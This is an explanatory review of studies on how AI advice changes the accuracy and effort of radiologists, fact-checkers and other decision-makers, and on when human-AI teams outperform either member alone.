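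A fair test of whether AI advice reduces the number of answers people keep open needs the same experts, or similar ones, to judge the same cases with and without the advice. If the number falls after an AI is introduced, something else may have caused the fall. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may also have bought better scanners, and clearer images leave less doubt. AI advice could also increase the number. An AI that points out a faint shadow the radiologist would have overlooked gives her something new to be unsure about.

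The response format must also leave room for the number of answers to change. McDuff and colleagues and Cusacovich and colleagues limited the length of people's lists, which didn't leave enough room. Bean and colleagues set no such limits, and people still named little more than one condition on average.

Replacing a cautious answer with a more specific one helps only if the specific answer is right often enough. Suppose a correct species name is worth 1 point, a correct genus is worth half a point, and any wrong name loses 1 point. A naturalist who is 95% sure of the genus can expect 0.425 points for naming it. She should name a species only if she is at least 71% sure of it.

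Without advice, she is 60% sure of her best guess at the species, so she stops at the genus. An AI then names a species, and she adopts it. If the AI is right 68% of the time in such cases, her average score falls to 0.36, and if it is right 75% of the time, her score rises to 0.50. Her records look equally precise either way, and anyone who counted only correct species names would report a large improvement in both cases, because she recorded none without advice.

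## Does AI advice reduce the effort and knowledge people bring?

AI advice can reduce how hard people work, how much they use knowledge the AI lacks, or both. A naturalist who copies down the species an AI names may have examined the beetle as carefully as ever or hardly looked at it. Even if she examined it carefully, she may have ignored where she found it, which the AI did not know. The radiologists in the INSEAD experiment kept working but made poorer use of the patient's history. In another experiment, fact-checkers worked less when they had AI advice but lost very little accuracy as a result.

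### When radiologists stop using the patient's history

Knowing why a doctor ordered an X-ray helps a radiologist interpret it. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a lung, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood and therefore cancer become more likely. An AI that sees only the image cannot make this distinction, so a radiologist can add the patient's history.

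*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* tested whether radiologists still use a patient's history when they can see an AI's prediction. It compared each of their assessments with a "fully informed" benchmark based on all the available information. Without AI, the history brought radiologists closer to the benchmark, especially in the cases where it was most valuable. When they saw the history together with the AI's prediction, they moved further from the benchmark in the cases where the history should have helped most.

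The real radiologists lost 2.6 times as much of the history's value as an ideal radiologist would. To illustrate what this could mean, suppose the image is four times as informative as the history, and the AI adds as much information about the image as the history would.

| | Average squared error without history | Average squared error with history | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 20 | 5 |
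| With AI, ideal radiologist | 20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| With AI, losing 2.6 times as much | 20 | 19.3 | 0.7 |

The history's value falls by 1.7 points for the ideal radiologist, which is no cause for concern. It falls by 4.3 points for the other radiologist, which leaves the history with effectively no value.

Better information about the image can make the history less valuable, but it cannot make the history harmful to someone who weighs the evidence correctly, because she can ignore what doesn't help. The reversal therefore suggests that radiologists combined the two sources badly. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers measured the history's value. If they ranked cases by how much the history had helped radiologists without AI, some cases would have ranked high by luck, and a second set of assessments of those cases would have looked worse with or without AI. Ranking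 the cases with separate data avoids this problem. INSEAD's published summary also gives no sample size and no margin of error for the figure of 2.6.

The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and among all but the most skilled radiologists. The researchers conclude that a hospital could not prevent it with a simple rule about which cases or which radiologists get AI advice. They think the loss occurred because radiologists paid less attention to the patient's history, not because they made less effort. If they are right, paying radiologists to work harder would not help much, because they could spend the extra effort on the image. Whether they read the history before or after seeing the AI's prediction might matter more.

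Clinical history is more useful in some cases than others. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, includes 84,515 explanations by readers who had some clinical context. The 54.9% that mentioned this context were somewhat more accurate than the rest (29.4% against 24.9%). A further comparison put the advantage at only 1.4 percentage points, with context helping on 29% of images and hurting on 27%. It helped most with conditions that the doctor's request often names or strongly implies, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. Spending less time on the history may therefore reduce a radiologist's average accuracy only slightly but matter a great deal in particular cases.

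### Why a good AI did not make radiologists more accurate

Agarwal and colleagues also varied whether radiologists saw AI predictions and clinical history, to study how people combine an AI's evidence with their own. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess cases from 324 past patients. Five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-rays and the histories, supplied the reference diagnoses. The AI saw only the X-rays but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

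The radiologists estimated the probability that each condition was present. The table shows the average gap between that probability and the specialists' verdict, coded as 0 or 1, for two broad groups of heart and lung abnormalities. The figures come from the estimated effects of each kind of information, and the reading times exclude one of the three versions of the experiment.

| What radiologists saw | Average error | Reading time per patient |
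|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 154 seconds |
| X-ray and AI prediction | 0.229 | 160 seconds |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 162 seconds |
| X-ray, history and AI prediction | 0.221 | 167 seconds |

The history reduced the average error by 4%, while the AI's predictions had no detectable effect on it, even though seeing them moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

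In the model that best fitted these results, radiologists gave the AI's evidence 26% of its full weight and their own 87%, and treated the two as independent. So AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 4 multiplied them by only about 1.4. General distrust of the AI probably does not fully explain this, because in a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of participants considered the AI inaccurate and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice.

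These radiologists took about 4% longer with AI advice, perhaps because they had more to read. AI did save radiologists time in a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Reading time is a poor measure of crowding out in both studies, because a radiologist can save time by skipping the patient's history or by letting the AI find an obvious abnormality that she would have found anyway.

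### Can radiologists undervalue both the AI and the history?

The two radiology experiments are compatible because they concern different parts of the evidence. A radiologist who relies too much on her own reading of the image can undervalue both the patient's history and the AI's prediction.

The model fitted by Agarwal and colleagues treats everything the radiologist knows as a single piece of evidence, so it could easily fail to detect that she had stopped using the patient's history. For example, if the image supplied 90% of that evidence and the history 10%, a radiologist who completely disregarded the history because of the AI's prediction, but read the image as before, would still appear to use about 90% of her own evidence, which is close to the actual estimate of 87%.

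The averages in the table don't settle the question either. The history reduced the error by 0.009 without AI advice and by 0.008 with it, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.01 either way, so the AI could have eliminated the history's benefit or doubled it. Reading times are equally inconclusive. The history added about 8 seconds per patient without AI advice and 7 with it, and the margin of error on the difference is about 7 seconds. An average can also hide the kind of reversal the INSEAD researchers describe, in which the history helps less where it matters most and perhaps more elsewhere.

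The public data from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could help settle this. In the largest version, each of 159 radiologists read 15 cases with each combination of information. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reused these data but left out the cases with clinical history because it studied how to combine radiologists with AI. A useful reanalysis would use independent experts' judgement to identify the cases where the history should change the diagnosis, then compare the history's effect on radiologists with and without AI advice.

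Another version of the experiment could help test the attention explanation. In this version, radiologists assessed all their patients without AI and then again with it, so they had read any available history before they saw a prediction. If AI makes the history less useful by drawing attention away from it, the history should lose less of its value here. However, only 35 radiologists took part, so the comparison might not be precise enough.

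A new experiment could record which parts of the patient history radiologists open or look at, to test whether those with AI advice pay less attention to the history or give it too little weight. In the first case, they would open the history less often but use it normally when they did. In the second, they would read it just as carefully, but it would change their assessments less. The experimenters would also need to estimate separate weights for the image, the history and the AI advice, which requires cases where these support different conclusions.

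### When better AI leads to less effort

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with recruiters, in which Dell'Acqua (2022) found that more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". People were also more accurate overall with the less precise AI, so an employer who chose the AI that was more accurate on its own would have ended up with worse decisions.

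Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations at the Wharton School, explains in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that it costs more to motivate employees to check an AI that is usually right, because they can expect careful checking to find nothing. Suppose checking an answer always reveals any error, and an employee earns a bonus only if she finds one. If she values the effort of checking at $1, the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong one time in ten, and at least $100 when it is wrong one time in a hundred.

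Less checking is sometimes the right response. If an error costs the employer $50 and the AI makes one error in every hundred decisions, checking an answer saves 50 cents on average, which isn't worth a dollar's effort. Less checking is a problem for the employer when errors cost enough to justify checking but employees have no reason to care, or when people stop checking answers the AI marks as doubtful.

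### How fact-checkers respond to an AI's confidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, two of whom also worked on the radiology experiment, measured how AI advice affects both effort and accuracy. They asked members of the US public to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true really were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and learned the right answer after each statement.

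In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. These similar averages could mean that people simply copied the AI. To test this, the researchers estimated V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing that the AI's probability that it is true is x. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 - x, whichever is larger.

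| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person with AI advice is right | Following the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People were considerably more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, giving a probability between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, where the AI was more confident, they were somewhat less accurate than they would have been if they had copied it. These gains and losses offset each other, so the team and the AI had nearly the same average accuracy.

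A designer can also use V(x) to predict how people would perform under untested arrangements, assuming that accuracy depends only on the probability a person sees. A reading of 70% should then have the same effect whether the AI rated every such statement 70% likely or rated half of them 50% and the other half 90%. If that holds, the designer can work out from V(x) which cases to leave to the AI and how much to tell people about the others. This doesn't require a separate theory of human biases or laziness, because V(x) already includes their effects on accuracy.

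The shape of the function determines whether people should see all of the AI's information. The estimated curve is roughly U-shaped and bends upwards throughout, so giving people separate probabilities for two groups of statements is never worse than giving them the average for both. If people cut their effort sharply once the AI was fairly confident, the curve could bend downwards in places, and an organisation would then do better to hide some of the information. Dell'Acqua's result suggests that this can happen, but the fact-checkers' response was too weak to cause it.

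### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who made at most eight judgements under each. Two of the arrangements used routing, meaning the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. The predictions in the table come from the first stage.

| Arrangement | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
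|---|---|---|---|
| Routing with advice | The AI's probability for each statement left to them | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Routing without advice | Only that 57% of the statements left to them were true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything, full advice | The AI's probability for each statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, simplified advice | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
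| People decide everything, no advice | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

When people had to decide every case, AI advice made them about 3.5 percentage points more accurate, which is augmentation. It did not produce complementarity, because people with advice still did not beat the AI alone, which was right 73.3% of the time. Routing the cases the AI was unsure about to people, and showing them its probability, was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people did contribute something. But showing them the probability added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

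This makes sense because an AI rating of 50% or 60% gives people little information about whether a statement is true. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about X-rays. For one group of lung abnormalities, they calculated that the best policy would use a radiologist in about half of cases if a missed diagnosis were serious enough. In most of those cases, the radiologist would work without the AI's prediction.

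Even a perfect way of combining the AI's judgement with people's would have added little accuracy for the fact-checkers. A statistical model given both the AI's probability and the answer of a person who had seen it was right 75.3% of the time, less than half a percentage point better than routing with advice. Asking people about the cases where the AI was confident would therefore have used their time for almost no gain.

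The predictions were close, but people without advice did 1.6 points better than the first stage implied, probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people. This violates the assumption behind V(x), though not by enough to change the ranking of the main arrangements. Participants could express caution by reporting a middling probability, but the researchers converted it into "true" or "false" before scoring accuracy, so the results don't show whether advice made people hedge less.

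### What the lost effort cost

The fact-checkers put in less effort with AI advice. When they decided every case, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement with full advice, compared with 48 without it, and reported using outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69%. The reduction was mostly on statements where the AI's confidence was high. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely to be true.

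Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much this weakened people's own evidence. Across all statements, the chance that it pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Among statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, it fell by 2.7 points. So people mostly saved effort where the AI was already confident, with little loss of accuracy.

This estimate counts only the loss that shows up in reading time, searches and the use of other sources. If the advice made people think less carefully without spending less time, as it may have done with the INSEAD radiologists, the estimate would not include that loss. The fact-checkers also had money at stake and received constant feedback, both of which discourage idleness, so the small effect of effort in this experiment may not carry over to an office where nobody finds out which answers were wrong.

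Overconfidence in their own evidence hurt participants' accuracy much more than giving the AI the wrong weight. When participants said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time, and when they said it was definitely true, it was false 16% of the time. Removing this overconfidence would raise their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

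Fact-checkers and radiologists both undervalued the AI relative to their own evidence, but for different reasons. The table shows the weight each group gave the evidence in a simple model where 1 is the correct weight for independent evidence.

| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 |

When their own evidence should have multiplied the odds by 4, radiologists multiplied them by about 3.3 and fact-checkers by about 9. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The numbers fit this explanation, though the two groups also had different tasks and AIs. If the explanation is right, telling fact-checkers how accurate an AI is would help them little, because they already gave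 its evidence nearly the right weight.

### What remains for people when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model at the time of the experiment. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 frontier model, with web search. They did this without new participants, by combining the first-stage estimate of V(x) with Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements.

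| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, full advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Routing with advice | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still handle about one statement in seven, but their work would add only about 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. On most of those statements, they would be barely better than the AI. If people decided everything with Sol's advice, the results would be 3.4 points worse than if Sol decided everything alone. An organisation that did this would see people perform much better than they had with GPT-4o, and might not notice that they were now making the results worse than the AI's own.

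Even this small remaining contribution from people may be an overestimate. The estimate assumes that people would do as well on statements Sol rates at 50% as they did on those GPT-4o rated at 50%. Many of the GPT-4o statements were probably easy to settle with a web search, which GPT-4o could not do. Sol has already searched, so the statements it still rates at 50% are likely to be harder for people too, and some may have no clear answer. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

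These estimates don't account for what people might forget or fail to learn over the years. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) explores this possibility with a mathematical model in which people's learning also adds to a shared stock of general knowledge. If people readily cut back their effort and AI recommendations become accurate enough, that shared knowledge can eventually vanish, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. People may then be better off with a moderately accurate AI than with a highly accurate one. The model shows how such a collapse could happen, but it isn't evidence that one is happening. The fact-checkers' effort dropped slightly, but a single session is too short to show whether shared knowledge is collapsing.

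### Five years of AI alerts in a hospital system

Hospitals that have used an AI for years provide longer-term evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, the lung clot in the opening example. In total, 389 radiologists signed the reports. Eight sites in one US health system introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

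Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year but only about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one anyway in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout. The researchers offer three explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the alerts were reliable, they may have become less critical, or they may have felt under pressure not to miss a clot that the AI had flagged. The first explanation would be welcome and the second worrying, but the rejection rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

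Records of how radiologists used the alerts are more informative about effort. The median radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's picture in only 32% of alerts. Those who did this about a quarter of the time agreed with 91% of the AI's positive findings. Agreement was only 81% both among radiologists who rarely did it and among those who did it most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI and the second was checking it carefully, a difference that agreement rates alone would not show.

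The alerts also arrived late. For the median radiologist, 99.7% appeared after she had opened the scan, so the AI served mainly as a second reader. This may have protected radiologists' own judgement, since people tend to follow advice less closely when they have formed a view first. But radiologists may not have reached a diagnosis by the time an alert appeared, and the median radiologist responded to an alert within four minutes.

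Radiologists found a clot in 10.11% of scans before they had the AI and 10.25% afterwards, but their decisions could still have changed considerably. If the AI flagged about 10.7% of scans every year, accepting 88% of its alerts instead of 70% would add nearly 2 diagnoses per 100 scans. Monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, so an increase of that size might not have stood out. The patients also changed, as the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

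Radiologists continued to find clots that the AI had not flagged, in 1.6% of all scans in the AI period. These were roughly 15% of the clots they diagnosed. If the diagnoses were correct, the hospital would have missed these clots by relying on the AI alone. Some of these patients had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of those follow-ups neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong in those cases, or the clot may have dissolved during treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how the AI affected diagnostic skill.

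## Do human-AI teams beat the better of their two members?

In experiments so far, human-AI teams usually have not beaten the better of their two members. People with AI advice tend to do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, as the fact-checkers did when they had to decide every case. In several exceptions, people had knowledge the AI lacked, or the two made different mistakes.

### Measuring the gain

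L_H, L_AI and L_T are the average losses (error rates, for example) of the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. Augmentation is L_H - L_T, or the team's score minus the human's when higher scores are better. Complementarity requires L_T to be smaller than both L_H and L_AI.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) also measures how much a team could have gained. In its example of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong and the human gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. A perfect team would improve on the AI by 13 decisions. It could gain 8 of these by siding with the human when only the human is right, which the paper calls inherent potential. The other 5 require an answer that neither member had alone, which it calls collaborative potential. For instance, if a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI detects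 no tumour, combining their information might lead to the correct diagnosis of a benign one. If the team gets 9 of the 25 decisions wrong, it has realised 4 of the 13 possible improvements.

Hemmer and colleagues trace this potential to two sources, each of which they tested in an experiment. The human and the AI may have different information, or they may have the same information but differ in how well they can use it.

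To test the effect of differences in information, researchers asked people to estimate the prices of 15 houses. The AI had each house's location, size and number of rooms. Some participants had only these facts, while others also saw a photograph that the AI did not have. Everyone made an estimate, saw the AI's estimate and then gave a final one. The table shows the average errors of the 101 people left after the researchers removed outliers.

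| | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
| With photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |

Only the team with photographs beat the AI by a statistically significant margin, about $15,000 in average error. The photographs gave people more opportunities to improve on the AI, and people used a larger share of those opportunities (45% instead of 34%). Their useful corrections reduced the average error by $27,860, but they also made some of the AI's estimates worse, which added back a net $12,789.

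In an experiment testing differences in ability, 144 people classified 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained to complement people by doing well on images they find hard. Each AI alone got 26.7% of the images wrong, and people alone got about 30% wrong. Teams with the ordinary AI got 24.7% wrong, and teams with the complementary AI got 14.6% wrong.

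However, the complementary AI had a higher error rate than the other AI on the full set of test images (33.8% compared with 26.7%). The researchers chose the 15 images so that both AIs would score the same. Their result shows that an AI is more useful when its mistakes differ from people's, but not whether this advantage would outweigh its lower accuracy in ordinary use.

### What happens on average

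The most cited evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. To compare results across tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

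| Experiments | Team compared with its better member | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| Decision tasks | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | -0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better alone | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The average team did 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many experiments the AI was already more accurate than the people it advised, which makes this augmentation less impressive. The figure may also be too high, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that experiments showing augmentation were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for complementarity.

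In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the effects came from creation tasks, so the average gain in those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people can supply, with routine filling-in that an AI can do. In most decision tasks, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then had to choose between the two answers.

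The result depended even more on which member was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues used the same kind of advice for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which is plausible but untested in the pooled data.

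The overall average of -0.23 therefore depends heavily on which AIs researchers studied. It is roughly what we would expect if the AI alone had outperformed the human alone in 69% of cases, since 69% of -0.54 plus 31% of +0.46 is -0.23. Experiments with weaker AIs or more skilled people could have produced a positive average. The AIs in the analysis also date from 2023 or earlier. Today's systems are much stronger, so the AI would now be the better member in more of these tasks. In the more recent data in *AutoAnalysis*, teams also performed worse on average than their better member.

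Seven medical studies show the same pattern. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed data from clinicians who gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The percentages below come from the paper's published counts. The last column gives the share of cases in which only the weaker member was right at first, which Hemmer and colleagues call the inherent potential.

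| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Inherent potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 14.4% |
| Heart recordings | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 9.9% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.4% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 8.9% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 16.3% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 12.0% |
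| Bowel lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 10.2% |

The team beat both members in the last three studies, the only three in which clinicians were better than the AI. In the other four, the clinicians mostly went wrong by rejecting good advice. In the bleeding study, for example, they kept a wrong answer 649 times when the AI was right, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one only 75 times. This does not fit well with Campagner and colleagues' description of the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a stronger AI discourages people from correcting its mistakes. The clinicians also had opportunities to help, since the inherent potential was similar in several of the successful and unsuccessful studies.

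Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism of the pooled results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice, so participants had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable, much like those in the film experiments.

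Human-AI teams did 0.12 standard deviations better than their better member when people received feedback, and 0.17 worse when they did not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can check whether they led to the right answer. But both estimated gains could be due to chance, and the 0.30 is based on only 24 effects. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that test whether feedback is the cause.

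People and AIs can do better when each answers before seeing the other's answer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers combined over 40,000 separate diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases and found that mixed groups of people and AIs were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs. People and AIs made different errors, so many of the errors cancelled out. In an AI-assisted decision, one person has to combine her own judgement with the AI's after she has seen its advice.

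### A team that beat the AI at ordering stock

A shop that orders too little stock loses sales, and one that orders too much pays to store what it can't sell. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned this problem into a game and had 69 people play it in a classroom. The players managed stocks of real clothing products over many periods without knowing future demand, and deliveries could arrive late or never.

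One source of advice in the game was a standard formula that estimates demand from past sales and sets a target stock level. The other was a language model that saw the formula's recommendation, the product description and the date, and could depart from the recommendation. Each player managed three products, each under a different arrangement. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over, which is practically impossible.

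| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

People who had the language model's advice and made the final decision scored 0.534, about 11% more than the model alone. Baek and colleagues had preregistered their hypotheses, and the difference was far too large to attribute to chance. Nobody played without advice, so the "human alone" in this comparison is a person using the formula. The experiment therefore shows that a person and a language model can together outperform either the model alone or a person with conventional software.

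Players were especially useful when the model failed to detect that an order was lost. Someone who still expects a lost delivery will order too little, and every later decision suffers until they realise it isn't coming. People could contribute much less when the model made the decisions and they could only guide it every four periods, and these teams did no better than the model alone.

An average gain like this does not prove that any individual player beat both the AI and her own unaided score. Suppose the AI scores 0.5 and two players score 0.3 and 0.7 without it. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 0.5 and 0.7. Their average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which is also above the AI's score, but neither player has beaten both the AI and her own unaided score.

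Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the minimum share of players who must have gained personally. Suppose the AI alone scores below 0.55, and 70% of people score above 0.55 with the AI, compared with 30% of similar people without it. Then at least 40% of people would score above 0.55 with the AI but not without it, so they would beat both the AI and their own unaided score. Using this method, the researchers estimate that at least 30% to 60% of players gained personally, depending on the product. The estimates are rough because each arrangement had only about 20 players per product.

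The result may also not last, because a stronger model might notice lost orders by itself. The simulations without people used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash. The scoring treated any overall loss as zero, so it does not show whether people or the AI were more prone to disastrous losses.

### How much could a team gain?

A team that always sides with its more accurate member does exactly as well as that member. To do better, it needs some sign of which member is right in each case. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof by Peng and colleagues that rules based only on the two members' overall accuracy cannot, in general, achieve complementarity.

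Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that the possible gain from working as a team depends on how often the members make the same mistakes and how well their confidence tracks whether they are right. Signal detection theory, the account of judgement behind one of the memory studies discussed earlier, can illustrate both points. Suppose two members are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, report exactly how strong their evidence is, and combine it perfectly. The table shows how often the team would be right, depending on how strongly the errors in the members' evidence are correlated.

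| Correlation between errors in the evidence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% |
| 0.4 | 79.0% |
| 0.8 | 76.1% |
| 0.95 | 75.3% |

If they could not tell strong evidence from weak, they would have to settle disagreements by tossing a coin, and their accuracy would stay at 75% however different their mistakes were. A person who becomes equally sure of everything after seeing AI advice, as many people in the film experiments seem to have done, can no longer use their confidence to help settle these disagreements.

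Guo and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that above a certain correlation no way of combining answers and confidence can produce a gain. In the standard theory, the gain shrinks as correlation rises but disappears only when the correlation is perfect. Their formula for the best possible team also gives impossible results. For two members who are each 75% accurate and make independent mistakes, it predicts a team accuracy of about 96%. But both would be wrong on one question in sixteen, so a team that chose between their answers could not exceed 93.75%. Guo and colleagues report that their predictions closely tracked the accuracy of real teams on image classification, but predictions can rise and fall with the data and still be too high. Their work supports looking for team members who make different mistakes and judge their confidence well, but it does not provide a reliable cut-off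 for correlation.

All these calculations assume that the members know how reliable they are. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. They ask when she can use the AI's advice and be certain of doing at least as well, on average, as she would without it. Despite the title, this question concerns augmentation, because they compare the team only with the human alone.

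If a forecaster knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth and to her own, she could benefit from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, she might not know which way to adjust. Suppose she forecasts that a company's sales will grow by 5%, and the AI's forecast is higher than she expected. Sales may in fact grow faster than 5%, in which case she should raise her forecast. But both forecasts may also draw on the same overoptimistic report, which may have influenced the AI's more than hers. The AI's high forecast would then be a sign that her own was already too high.

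Byun and Wilder show that she can guarantee an improvement if the AI's predictions rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount and its errors are not positively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, she needs

γ < δ(1 - R²)

where δ is the weakest link between the AI's predictions and the truth that she considers possible, γ is the largest overlap between its errors and hers, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that her own forecasts explain. (Both δ and γ are covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities move together.) If her forecasts explain half of the variation, the overlap must be less than half of δ. If they explain 90%, it must be less than a tenth. A good forecaster can therefore tolerate much less overlap before the guarantee disappears.

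Byun and Wilder found that the forecasting errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. However, a guarantee is a demanding standard, and someone might reasonably follow advice that will probably help her even if she cannot rule out harm. She could also learn how the AI's errors relate to her own by comparing past forecasts with what happened. This may be one reason teams did better with feedback in the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

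### Is the better member the right yardstick?

Comparing a human-AI team with its better member shows whether an organisation would do better to use the human or the AI alone. The comparison has several weaknesses as a general measure of good collaboration.

Researchers can make the comparison only once they know the correct answers, so a clinician cannot use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice on her current patient. The result also applies to a particular set of cases, group of people and version of the AI. Ferrario and colleagues point out that nobody has specified how well a finding of complementarity must hold when any of these change. A hospital that tested its team last year may have updated the AI since, and its clinicians may have changed how they use it.

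Chance errors also inflate the better member's score. Experimenters usually do not know which member is truly better, so they compare the team with whichever scored higher. Suppose the human and the AI both have a true accuracy of 70%, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The higher of their two scores will average about 71.7%. On average, a team with a true accuracy of 71% would therefore appear to do worse than its better member.

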